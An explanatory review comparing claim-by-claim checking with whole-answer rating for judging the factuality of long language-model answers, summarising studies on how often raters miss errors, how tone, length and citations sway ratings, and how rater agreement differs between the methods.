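# Rating the factuality of long answers: claim-by-claim checking compared with whole-answer rating

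## Two ways to rate the factuality of a long answer

Factuality evaluation measures how much of what a text asserts is correct. Short answers are easy to check. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra, and any other reply is wrong. Long answers from language models are harder because they mix true and false statements, often in one sentence. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people split ChatGPT biographies into separate pieces of information. The biographies averaged 155 words and contained about 35 pieces each, and in 40% of the sentences some pieces were supported and others were not.

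A rater can read a long answer through and give one judgment of its factuality (holistic rating), or split it into small statements and look each one up (claim-by-claim checking). People and language models both use these methods, and developers now use models to rate other models' answers in bulk. Developers also train models on these ratings, so mistakes in the ratings can carry over into the models.

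The following answer, to a request for a short life of Marie Curie, is useful for comparing the two:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and studied at the Sorbonne. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and won the 1911 Chemistry prize for discovering radium and polonium. She died in 1935.

One thing in it is wrong. Curie died in 1934.

### Judging the whole answer

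A holistic rating can be a score, a preference between two answers, or a yes/no flag for errors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used all three to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7, ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and filled in a list of yes/no boxes, including one for "hallucination", the field's word for made-up information.

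Other projects divide the work among different people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a separate group to mark each answer yes or no for ten kinds of error, including factual error. The factual-error mark is still a holistic rating, even though it sounds more like checking than a score does, because it covers the whole answer and the rater need not point to the wrong statement.

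A rater in a hurry might give the Curie answer a 5, prefer it to a vaguer one, or tick "no errors", because it is fluent and specific and includes the facts that many people half remember (Warsaw, radium, two Nobel Prizes). None of these ratings requires looking up the year of death. Hosking and colleagues expect raters to take this kind of shortcut, since judging fluency takes less effort than checking facts.

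A more careful rater might catch the wrong year and set the flag to "yes", but the answer would then get the same mark as one invented from start to finish. Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with two biographies. A source supports two-thirds of the statements in one and a tenth of those in the other, but an all-or-nothing standard gives both zero.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, prompted language models to rate answers using a reference text and a rubric that named correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. The prompt told them not to break the answer up explicitly. Zhang points out that this instruction limits what the model writes, not what it computes. A model could in principle go through the claims one by one internally and report only a verdict. The two procedures involve different work for human raters, but with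 models an experimenter can be sure only that the instructions and the output differ.

### Checking claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking has four steps.

1. **Split.** The checker turns the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. This is called decomposition, and the Curie answer yields about ten claims. Each one has to make sense without the rest of the answer, so "She died in 1935" becomes "Marie Curie died in 1935", a self-contained claim.
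2. **Find sources.** For each claim, the checker looks for passages that bear on it, in an encyclopedia, a search engine or a fixed set of documents.
3. **Judge.** The verifier, a person or a model, compares the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. **Aggregate.** The verdicts become a single number, usually the share of claims that the sources support. That share is the answer's factual precision.

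In the Curie answer, the verifier checks the claim that Curie died in 1935 against a biography, finds the year given as 1934, and marks the claim as unsupported. The other claims pass, so precision is about 90%, and there is a record of which claim failed and what the source says instead. Catching the error takes no special alertness, because the year of death is on a list of claims that the verifier has to work through.

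Min and colleagues ran these steps with paid freelancers on biographies of 183 people. To save time, a language model split the biographies into claims and annotators corrected the result. A second set of annotators removed claims unrelated to the person, then checked the rest against English Wikipedia and labelled each as supported or not. Lage and Ostermann (2025) describe an automatic version of these steps in *OpenFActScore*. One model extracts the claims, and a search program fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each. A second model is then given the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The score is the proportion of claims that the second model labels true.

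The idea of counting small units of content is older than chatbots. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau evaluated summaries by dividing several human summaries of the same material into content units and looking for those units in a new summary, giving more weight to units that more of the people had included. Meanwhile, fact-verification researchers were checking claims against large collections such as Wikipedia, though mostly one human-written sentence at a time. Min and colleagues combined the two approaches in FActScore, which rates model answers. Instead of checking whether a text contained the expected content, as Nenkova and Passonneau had, they checked whether a source supported the content it did contain. They call each unit an "atomic fact", but "claim" is a clearer name because the unit may be false.

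Some earlier evaluators rated sentences and added a label for partial support, but Min and colleagues argue that raters can disagree about what "partial" means. Others required support for every part of the text, so a single unsupported detail made the whole text fail. Splitting sentences into smaller units reduces both problems but leaves many more things to check.

### What the verdicts do and do not establish

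A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. If the only source is an encyclopedia that misprints the year of Curie's death as 1935, the claim that she died in 1935 is supported but false. Under the rating instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), raters ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and leave that to a separate task. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) also describes how a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the cited document is itself wrong.

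A true claim also fails if the checker's source doesn't include it. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and attributed three of those labels to annotator error, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. One concerned Zamfir Arbore, who worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper mentions him, but his own page does not mention the newspaper. An "unsupported" verdict therefore covers both claims that a source contradicts and claims that the checker could not find.

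Precision also doesn't penalize an answer for omitting important facts. If the Curie answer left out both Nobel Prizes and gave the correct year, every remaining claim would pass, but it would not be a good short biography of Marie Curie. Factual recall measures what share of the facts that should be in an answer are actually there. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) note in *Beyond Precision* that most existing methods measure only precision. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method with the example of a biography of Mary I of England that states correct facts but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

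Recall is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to decide what belongs in the answer before anyone can count what is missing. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that it is usually impossible to list everything an ideal long answer should include. A holistic rater can at least notice that a life of Curie has no science in it. A checker who sees only a list of claims from the answer has nothing to prompt them to notice the omission. Zhang makes the same observation about model raters, which can verify every claim in an incomplete answer and still rate the answer as supported.

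The last distinction is between whether raters agree and whether they are correct. Researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) defines as the extent to which several annotators apply the same labels to the same items. The raw figure can be misleadingly high. If two raters each tick "no errors" on 95% of answers at random, without reading anything, they will still agree about 90% of the time, so statisticians prefer measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Even after this correction, raters can agree and be wrong, as when five hurried raters all pass the Curie answer. Researchers rely on agreement because of what Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, call the fundamental assumption that data are reliable, meaning consistent, if the people labelling them can be shown to agree.

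Consistent ratings are not necessarily correct. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one automatic rater with two human panels that had scored the same items. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of 1, yet the automatic rater looked strongly validated against one panel and was uncorrelated with the other. High reliability therefore did not make the panels interchangeable, though the comparison covers a single dataset and does not show which panel, if either, was right.

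To measure accuracy, a researcher needs some labels that do not come from the raters under test. One way is to hide claims whose correct label is already known among the others and count how many the checker gets right. These known-answer items differ from attention checks. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to a different question, and raters marked them below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the raters were paying attention, but weak evidence that they would have looked up a date.

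### Why a missed error can be rewarded

Preference training is the process of training a model to produce answers that raters, or a model of their ratings, prefer. Ouyang and colleagues set out the standard version. People first write example answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a number *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as

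P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, and training adjusts it towards answers with a high *r*. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), preference training is now one of several stages in making a chatbot, and language models often supply the preferences instead of people.

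No one in this process has to record whether a statement is true. Suppose a rater compares the Curie answer, which gives a false year for her death, with a correct one that ends "She died in the mid-1930s, aged 66". If the rater checks nothing, they may well prefer the exact year, and the reward model then learns to rank the answer with the false year higher. Such a choice probably teaches the model a general preference for firm, precise dates over cautious ones, rather than anything about Curie, because one comparison among tens of thousands will hardly affect what it learns about a single fact. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong.

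Preference training does not necessarily make models less truthful overall. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, the model it started from, on tasks such as summarizing a given text (21% against 41%). In those tasks the source is in the prompt, so a rater can catch an invention by reading, whereas nothing on the rater's screen reveals the Curie error. The instructions also mattered, because the contractors put helpfulness first during training and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

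Replacing human raters with models changes the kind of mistake to expect. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while model preference data have less noise and more bias. For example, a tired person may miss one wrong date and catch the next, but a model that tends to accept confidently stated dates will do so throughout the dataset. Anyone who measures only agreement will mistake this consistency for quality.

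### The questions that decide between them

The case for checking claims depends first on how many factual errors whole-answer raters miss. If attentive raters caught nearly all of them, there would be little reason to check each claim. The Curie answer shows how raters can miss an error, but because it is an invented example, it can't show how often this happens.

Claim-by-claim checking also takes more work. A 155-word biography with 35 claims requires up to 35 searches and 35 verdicts, while a whole-answer rater reads a few sentences and gives one rating. Models can do much of this work if their verdicts are good enough.

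The hardest question is whether claim-by-claim checking still works when answers need expert knowledge. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the facts in biographies are mostly specific and undisputed, and Wikipedia is reasonably consistent with itself. They warn that the method does not apply where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often conflict. Much of what people now ask AI systems to write has these problems, including deep research reports, which are long, sourced documents that an AI agent produces after searching and reading many others. Anyone can look up a date of death, but it may take a specialist to judge whether a drug trial supports a report's conclusion, even when the trial is available to read.

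## Rating the answer as a whole, and how many errors raters miss

For a holistic rating, a crowdworker usually reads a prompt and two answers, then rates each answer on a short form. Hosking and colleagues told raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to score each answer by how happy they would be with it. Each answer appeared four times, each time next to one from a different model. The researchers averaged the four scores and took the majority verdict for the yes/no error flags.

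The wording of the rating form affects what raters pay attention to. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked people how far they agreed that an answer was "helpful and informative", a question that does not mention accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), on chatbot answers to patients' questions, five physicians rated medical accuracy and flagged made-up facts, while ten lay readers rated the same answers only for how trustworthy, understandable and actionable they were.

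Language models rate answers from a prompt instead of a form. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a scientific question and two answers with citations. The prompt told the model to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and use of citations, then reply with a single letter, A or B. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever answer comes first. The models could not open the cited sources.

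Human raters can look things up, though they may have little time for it. Hosking and colleagues told their error flaggers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid the flaggers £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so the typical flagger spent less than three minutes on a pair, with seven kinds of error to look for in each answer.

### How many factual errors crowdworkers caught

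Crowdworkers checked 1,500 texts for errors, and Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of them more carefully themselves to count the errors the crowdworkers had missed. Five models wrote the texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Some prompts included an instruction about tone, which the crowdworkers did not see. One version told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the subject well, and another told it to respond cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The researchers left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

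| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers flagged a factual error in | The authors found one in | Implied undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | about 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | about 91% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | about 43% |

The undercount is the fraction by which the crowdworkers' rate falls short of the authors' rate. For ordinary answers, it is 1 − 4.3/20.3, or about 79%.

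Tone also reversed the accuracy ranking. The crowdworkers' flags made the assertive answers look the most accurate and the hesitant ones the least, but the authors found the opposite. They suggest that hesitant answers contain fewer errors because they tend to be shorter and make fewer claims. A developer who used the crowdworkers' flags to choose between the two styles would have picked the assertive one, which had about twice as many faulty answers.

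These percentages compare two overall rates and don't track whether crowdworkers caught each faulty answer. Suppose 203 of 1,000 ordinary answers contain an error and crowdworkers flag 43 answers. If all 43 flags are correct, the crowdworkers missed 160 faulty answers, or 79%. If 13 of the flags are false alarms, they missed 173, or 85%. The undercount is therefore the minimum share of faulty answers that crowdworkers missed, as long as the authors' error rate is right and holds for the texts the authors did not check.

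The expert labels came from the same people who expected crowdworkers to miss errors, and they acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. If the 300 texts were spread evenly over the five versions of the prompt (the other two asked for simple or complex language), each percentage comes from about 60 texts, and 20.3% is roughly a dozen faulty ones. With so few texts, the true rate could be between about 12% and 32%. Even 12% would be nearly three times what the crowdworkers reported, so the undercount is hard to attribute to chance. The difference between 79% and 91% is much less certain.

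Lack of time for searching explains only part of the gap. The crowdworkers also flagged answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed something in the article. They could check this without an outside source, because the article was on the screen. They flagged it in only 5.0% of ordinary answers, while the authors flagged it in 15.2%. For assertive answers, the figures were 2.6% and 19.3%. Many raters evidently did not compare the answer with the request closely enough.

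### How an overall impression spreads

Part of the trouble is that raters find it hard to judge accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question. Raters should have marked these as irrelevant, but they had no reason to mark them as factually wrong more often than usual, since the statements could still be true and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the answer, which then influences how they rate it for each type of error.

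A confident tone can have the same effect in the other direction. Across all the texts, overall quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and with complexity of language (0.53). These correlations don't show which caused which, because raters may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence of the direction, because the researchers set the tone themselves and what raters flagged changed with it.

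To estimate how much each type of error lowers an answer's overall score, the researchers used one group's error flags to predict the other group's overall scores. They used Lasso regression, which gives each predictor a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Here a weight is the expected drop in the score when the error is present. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusing to answer had by far the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones.

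Flags for factual errors may predict scores poorly because the flags are inaccurate, even if scorers care about facts. The flags in this calculation came from crowdworkers, who missed most factual errors in the later experiment. Refusals are obvious to both crowdworkers and scorers. The raters agreed with each other far more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

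Small changes to the form do affect scores. The error flaggers gave each answer an overall score after ticking the boxes, and for almost every type of error, their scores followed the flags more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Asking about errors first therefore brings them to mind when the rater chooses a score, but it cannot help with errors the rater did not find.

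Training on such scores may reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which its developer had trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Cohere's Command 52B received similar quality scores while sounding less assertive, so good ratings do not require an assertive tone.

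### Useful-looking answers with weak citations

Citations give raters something to check. Liu and colleagues studied how well this works on four search engines that wrote their own answers with links to web pages. They put 1,450 questions to each engine in February and March 2023 and hired 34 trained crowdworkers to judge the answers. For each answer, a crowdworker first rated how fluent and useful it seemed, then opened the cited pages and decided, sentence by sentence, whether they backed what the answer said. Both steps together took about four minutes per answer.

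On first impression, raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness. But on average the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
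| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat was rated the most useful, although its citations supported only one sentence in nine. Across the four engines, usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96. This is weak evidence of a relationship because it comes from only four averages, and Bing Chat is far from the others on both measures. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to about −0.8 and is based on three points. The average usefulness ratings also differed by less than 0.3 of a point, so they barely distinguished the engines.

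Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. An engine that copies a sentence from a web page can cite the page accurately, but the sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied material about biological evolution. The citations were accurate but the answer was irrelevant, so raters had good reason to mark it down. An engine that strays from its sources can more easily write something that sounds relevant. On this account, raters were rewarding relevance, and the answers that seemed more relevant tended to have worse citations.

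The study shows less about factuality than its percentages suggest, because it measured whether readers could verify an answer, not whether the answer was correct. A sentence without a supporting citation may still be true. The results do show that a person can call an answer helpful and then, within minutes, find that its sources fail to support much of it. Raters' judgments of helpfulness gave almost no information about how well the sources supported an answer.

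### Which errors change a preference

A rater who notices an error may still prefer the answer that contains it. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) took 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They paired the top-voted human answer to each with one of similar length by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023. People with degrees in seven fields, from physics to law, highlighted the faulty passages in both answers, explained what was wrong, and chose the better answer. These raters marked about 1,800 passages for factual errors, irrelevance, missing information, unhelpful examples or links, and false assumptions in the question.

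The raters preferred the GPT-4 answer 80.7% of the time, ranging from 67% in physics to 91% in history. Both kinds of answer scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness and on the quality of examples and links, so factual errors were not the main complaint about either writer. GPT-4 gave some web addresses that were wrong or invented. The raters had been looking for this kind of fault, but they still favoured GPT-4's answers overall.

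In their written reasons, the raters cited clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding, none of which were on the list of errors. Fluent answers by a strong model may simply be easier to like. GPT-4 may also have deserved to win. It did better than the human writers in every field on the researchers' overall score, but that score includes the preference itself, so it isn't independent support for it. The raters also disagreed a good deal about which answer was better. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement averaged 0.36, and in physics it was 0.01.

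Finding out which errors change a preference would require altering one error at a time and asking raters again. Sachdeva and colleagues came closest to this by having a model rewrite answers to fill in missing information. Three people compared the old and new versions and preferred the new one about 84% of the time. Completeness can't be the only reason, because for one set of Reddit questions they judged the new answer more complete in 62% of cases and called the rest a tie, yet preferred it every time. The rewriting may also have improved the style. Sachdeva and colleagues take the preferences as a sign that the new answers were accurate, but preferences can't show this unless someone also checks the facts.

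A factual error probably affects a rating most when the rater notices it and thinks it matters to the question. A rater who only wants an explanation may not care about invented links. This is a problem for preference training, because a rater's choice doesn't record which errors they noticed, or which they noticed but decided to ignore.

### Do people notice errors in newer answers?

The 2023 experiments used Falcon 40B, Llama 2 and the March 2023 version of Bing Chat, which are generations behind today's chatbots. One in five of their answers contained a factual error, but that rate may not apply to current models. It still matters whether people notice the errors that remain, and more recent studies give some reason to doubt that they do.

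The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary users. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people put their own questions to two unnamed chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. They gathered more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. They then added terms for features such as length and number of citations to the preference formula that reward models use, and found that longer answers won more often, as did answers with more citations.

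For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it. Supporting citations raised an answer's score by 0.29 for each unit on the study's normalised scale, and irrelevant ones raised it by 0.27. Either increase would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded answers for having citations, almost regardless of whether the cited pages supported the claims.

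One reason for caution is that a model supplied the labels. Another is that the results are correlations, so users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. The votes were not random, though, since three experts who judged 100 of the same pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers judging answers in science behave somewhat differently. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers and found a slight preference for answers that cited a wider range of sources, and a slight dislike of large numbers of citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. This conflicts less with the website votes than it appears to, because the analysis holds the range of sources fixed. Extra citations then mostly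 repeat the same sources, which readers may reasonably find tiresome.

Better evidence that experts check answers comes from a smaller set of 169 choices made by judges with doctoral-level training. Answers whose citation numbers did not match their reference lists were about 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen for each standard deviation of mismatch. The judges could open the sources, but they could notice a missing reference without doing so. This result therefore shows that the judges paid attention to the page, but not whether they compared the claims with the cited papers. These results are also correlations.

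The model raters did not penalize mismatches in the same way. When the researchers corrupted one answer's reference list, scrambled titles and wrong years reduced how often each of the four models chose that answer by 6 to 20 percentage points, while links to the wrong papers reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. A wrong link would hinder a reader checking a claim more than a wrong year would. The models also penalized an incorrect past year more than a future year, even though a published paper cannot have a future date.

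Few studies have checked whether the answer users preferred contained false statements. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers fact-checked a sample of 50 and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error, typically a figure that was slightly off or an invented book title credited to a real author. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. These numbers are far too small to estimate a rate. One user's knowledge of Italian comics helped them catch an error after they questioned the chatbot until it made something up. Another user, who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, dismissed correct answers as propaganda because of prior beliefs.

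Medical answers are harder to rate, since most readers cannot judge them from general knowledge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians sort GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. Lay readers, who did not know where the answers came from, judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, a difference of only eight percentage points. They judged 81% of answers written by doctors valid.

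But the model is old, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. "Low accuracy" also included answers that physicians only doubted. The readers were imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a real symptom might read the answer more carefully, or might be more eager to believe it. Labels influenced the physicians in this study as well. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know found no significant difference.

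*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement for longer medical answers. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers read chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They first rated the accuracy of each answer as a whole on a three-point scale, then went through it in sections split at line breaks. GPT-5 also searched the answers for errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers settled disagreements among the raters and between the raters and GPT-5.

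Whole-answer ratings were only loosely correlated with the number of faulty sections (−0.39). Most answers of three or more sections that received the highest rating contained at least one section with an error, and in several, more than half the sections were faulty. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common rating was still "fully accurate".

Annotators still missed most errors when they looked at one section at a time. A single annotator found only about 20% of the sections that the experts or fact-checkers ultimately judged wrong. GPT-5 found 71% of the sections the experts judged wrong and 80% of those the fact-checkers judged wrong. Reading section by section is evidently not the same as checking each claim, even though the annotators without medical careers had to name at least one source.

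The exact figures depend on how the researchers found the errors. They sent sections for a decision mainly when someone had raised a doubt, so a section whose error everyone missed usually still counts as correct. GPT-5 had helped choose the sections, which favours it in the comparison, and its comments may have swayed the people deciding, who could read them. Some prompts also contained a deliberate false statement, so the answers had more errors than usual. New runs of GPT-5 and runs of Google's Gemini did worse than the original GPT-5 run but still found far more errors than a single annotator.

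*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also found that when models and human annotators disagreed, the people who settled the disputes mostly sided with the models, even where the human labels came from a majority vote among experts. The models had again supplied detailed reasons, and a well-argued objection can persuade a tired judge even when it is wrong.

When raters miss errors, a good checker can also look bad. Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against only the sections where all annotators agreed. Only six of these 1,339 sections had an error label. GPT-5 found five of the six, but only 2% of the errors it reported matched a label, so nearly all its reports looked like false alarms. When experts or fact-checkers reviewed the disputed sections, they upheld 90% of its reports.

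## The same answers rated whole and in parts

Cecil and Freedman's annotators always rated the whole answer before its sections, so their first impression may have affected the section ratings. Two other teams compared the methods more directly by having people rate the same texts both ways. One team used summaries of long documents, and the other used answers to patients' questions. Both mainly measured how closely the raters agreed.

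### Clause ratings vary less from rater to rater

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, studied how people judge whether a source document supports a long summary of it. They surveyed 162 papers and found 44 that used human raters on long summaries. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of these, and only 12 papers reported how well the raters agreed.

The researchers compared the methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories (from the SQuALITY dataset) and biomedical papers (from PubMed). The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. For the clause-level ratings, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three freelancers marked each piece as supported or not. A summary's score was the percentage of supported pieces. For the whole-summary ratings, three people gave each summary a single score. The table shows the average standard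 deviation between raters of the same summary, in points out of 100.

| Summaries | Rated whole | Rated by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with models blocked from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The drop was largest for SQuALITY, but that comparison was also the least controlled. The whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study, whose annotators had editing experience and had helped create the dataset. Krishna and colleagues hired different people for the clause ratings, so the raters changed along with the method. For PubMed, they collected both sets of ratings themselves, and the drop was smaller.

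Part of the drop also comes from averaging many verdicts, which cancels out random mistakes. By the researchers' count, a 24-word summary has two or three clauses, so one of 227 words has perhaps 25. If raters read nothing and marked each clause as supported with a probability of 90%, each rater's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 25), or 6 points, which is lower than any figure in the table. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence of careful reading. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which annotators' agreement on individual clauses was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

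Both methods ranked the summary writers, human and model, in the same order. Whole-summary ratings may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which of a few clearly different systems is better, although Krishna and colleagues estimated each system's average more precisely from the clause ratings.

### Physicians agree on correctness by sentence and on relevance by answer

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), first released as LongQAEval, tested whether the same advantage holds for medical answers and for qualities other than factual support. It used 100 real questions from users of a health app, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. The researchers hired six other physicians and split them into two groups of three. Each group rated the 150 answers to half of the questions.

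Every physician rated those answers both ways. They rated some answers whole first and others by sentence first, so that neither method always benefited from a second reading. The researchers also randomized the order of the questions. For the sentence ratings, physicians saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Each time, they rated how far they agreed that the text was correct, was relevant to the question, and communicated risks, such as reasons not to take a drug.

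| Agreement between physicians on | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence verdicts combined per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

To combine the sentence ratings, the researchers counted an answer as incorrect if any rated sentence was incorrect. For relevance and risks, they counted an answer as meeting the standard if at least one sentence met it.

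Splitting the answers raised agreement on correctness but lowered it sharply on relevance. One question in the study was "what causes ringworm?", and the physician's answer ends with a sentence about antifungal treatment. One rater might call that sentence irrelevant because the patient asked about causes, while another might think that anyone who asks about ringworm wants to know how to treat it. Both could still agree that the answer as a whole addresses the question. Agreement on risks was low with both methods, probably because a missing warning isn't in any sentence, so the rater has to work out what the answer should have said.

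The correctness figures need some care too. The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which compares the observed agreement P with the agreement expected if raters chose equally often among *k* options:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

This formula doesn't account for raters who nearly always choose the same option. With three options, raters who each marked a random 97% of sentences correct would agree about 94% of the time and score 0.91. The physicians judged nearly all the sentences correct, so their higher agreement on single sentences may be partly because there was little to disagree about.

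At the end of the study, each physician rated six answers again. They repeated their own correctness verdicts 97% of the time for whole answers but only 86% for sentences. Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but this result does not support the idea that sentence ratings are more consistent in every way.

### Correct answers can lose marks, and faulty ones can pass

The two methods disagreed most about the answers that physicians had written.

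| Writer of the answer | Average length (tokens, i.e. words or parts of words) | Correctness, rated whole | Correctness, rated by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers ranked clearly last on whole-answer ratings, but almost everything in them was rated correct when the sentences were rated individually. The sentence ratings are probably more accurate here, because a team of doctors had already curated these answers as the dataset's reference answers. Whole-answer rating can therefore penalize correct answers as well as miss errors. Training a model on the whole-answer scores would have steered it away from the physicians' style for no factual reason.

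Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for information, or preferred the way the models presented it. Length alone doesn't explain the scores well. GPT-4's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the physicians' but scored 0.14 higher, while Llama's were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's and scored only 0.01 higher.

Raters may also have counted omissions as errors. On whole-answer ratings, the physicians' answers scored only 0.03 for communicating risks, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for Llama. A rater who thinks an answer lacks an important warning may hesitate to call it correct, even if every sentence in it is true. If so, the low correctness score partly reflects a real weakness in completeness, which sentence ratings don't measure.

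Separate evidence suggests that whole-answer ratings follow length. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), raters scored news summaries by 12 systems for how well they covered the important content of the article. The systems' average scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the length of their summaries. Longer summaries can cover more, which could justify this correlation. But ratings that people gave without seeing the article had a correlation of 0.83 with length and 0.93 with the first set of scores, so access to the article hardly changed which systems people preferred.

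Whole ratings can also be too generous. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful to the source or not. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. To find out whether raters had applied this rule, the researchers had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence verdict, which corresponds to the rule, and with its average verdict. The human labels followed the average more closely for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

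Mistakes by the models could produce this pattern, because one false alarm affects the lowest verdict more than the average. So the researchers looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. A human reviewer agreed that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five were unfaithful. These disputed summaries made up 2% to 40% of those that people had passed, depending on the collection.

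These raters and the physicians made opposite mistakes, but both groups may have been rating their overall impression. A mostly correct summary makes a good impression despite one bad sentence, and a brief answer makes a poor one even when it contains no errors.

### Near-perfect agreement with many missed errors

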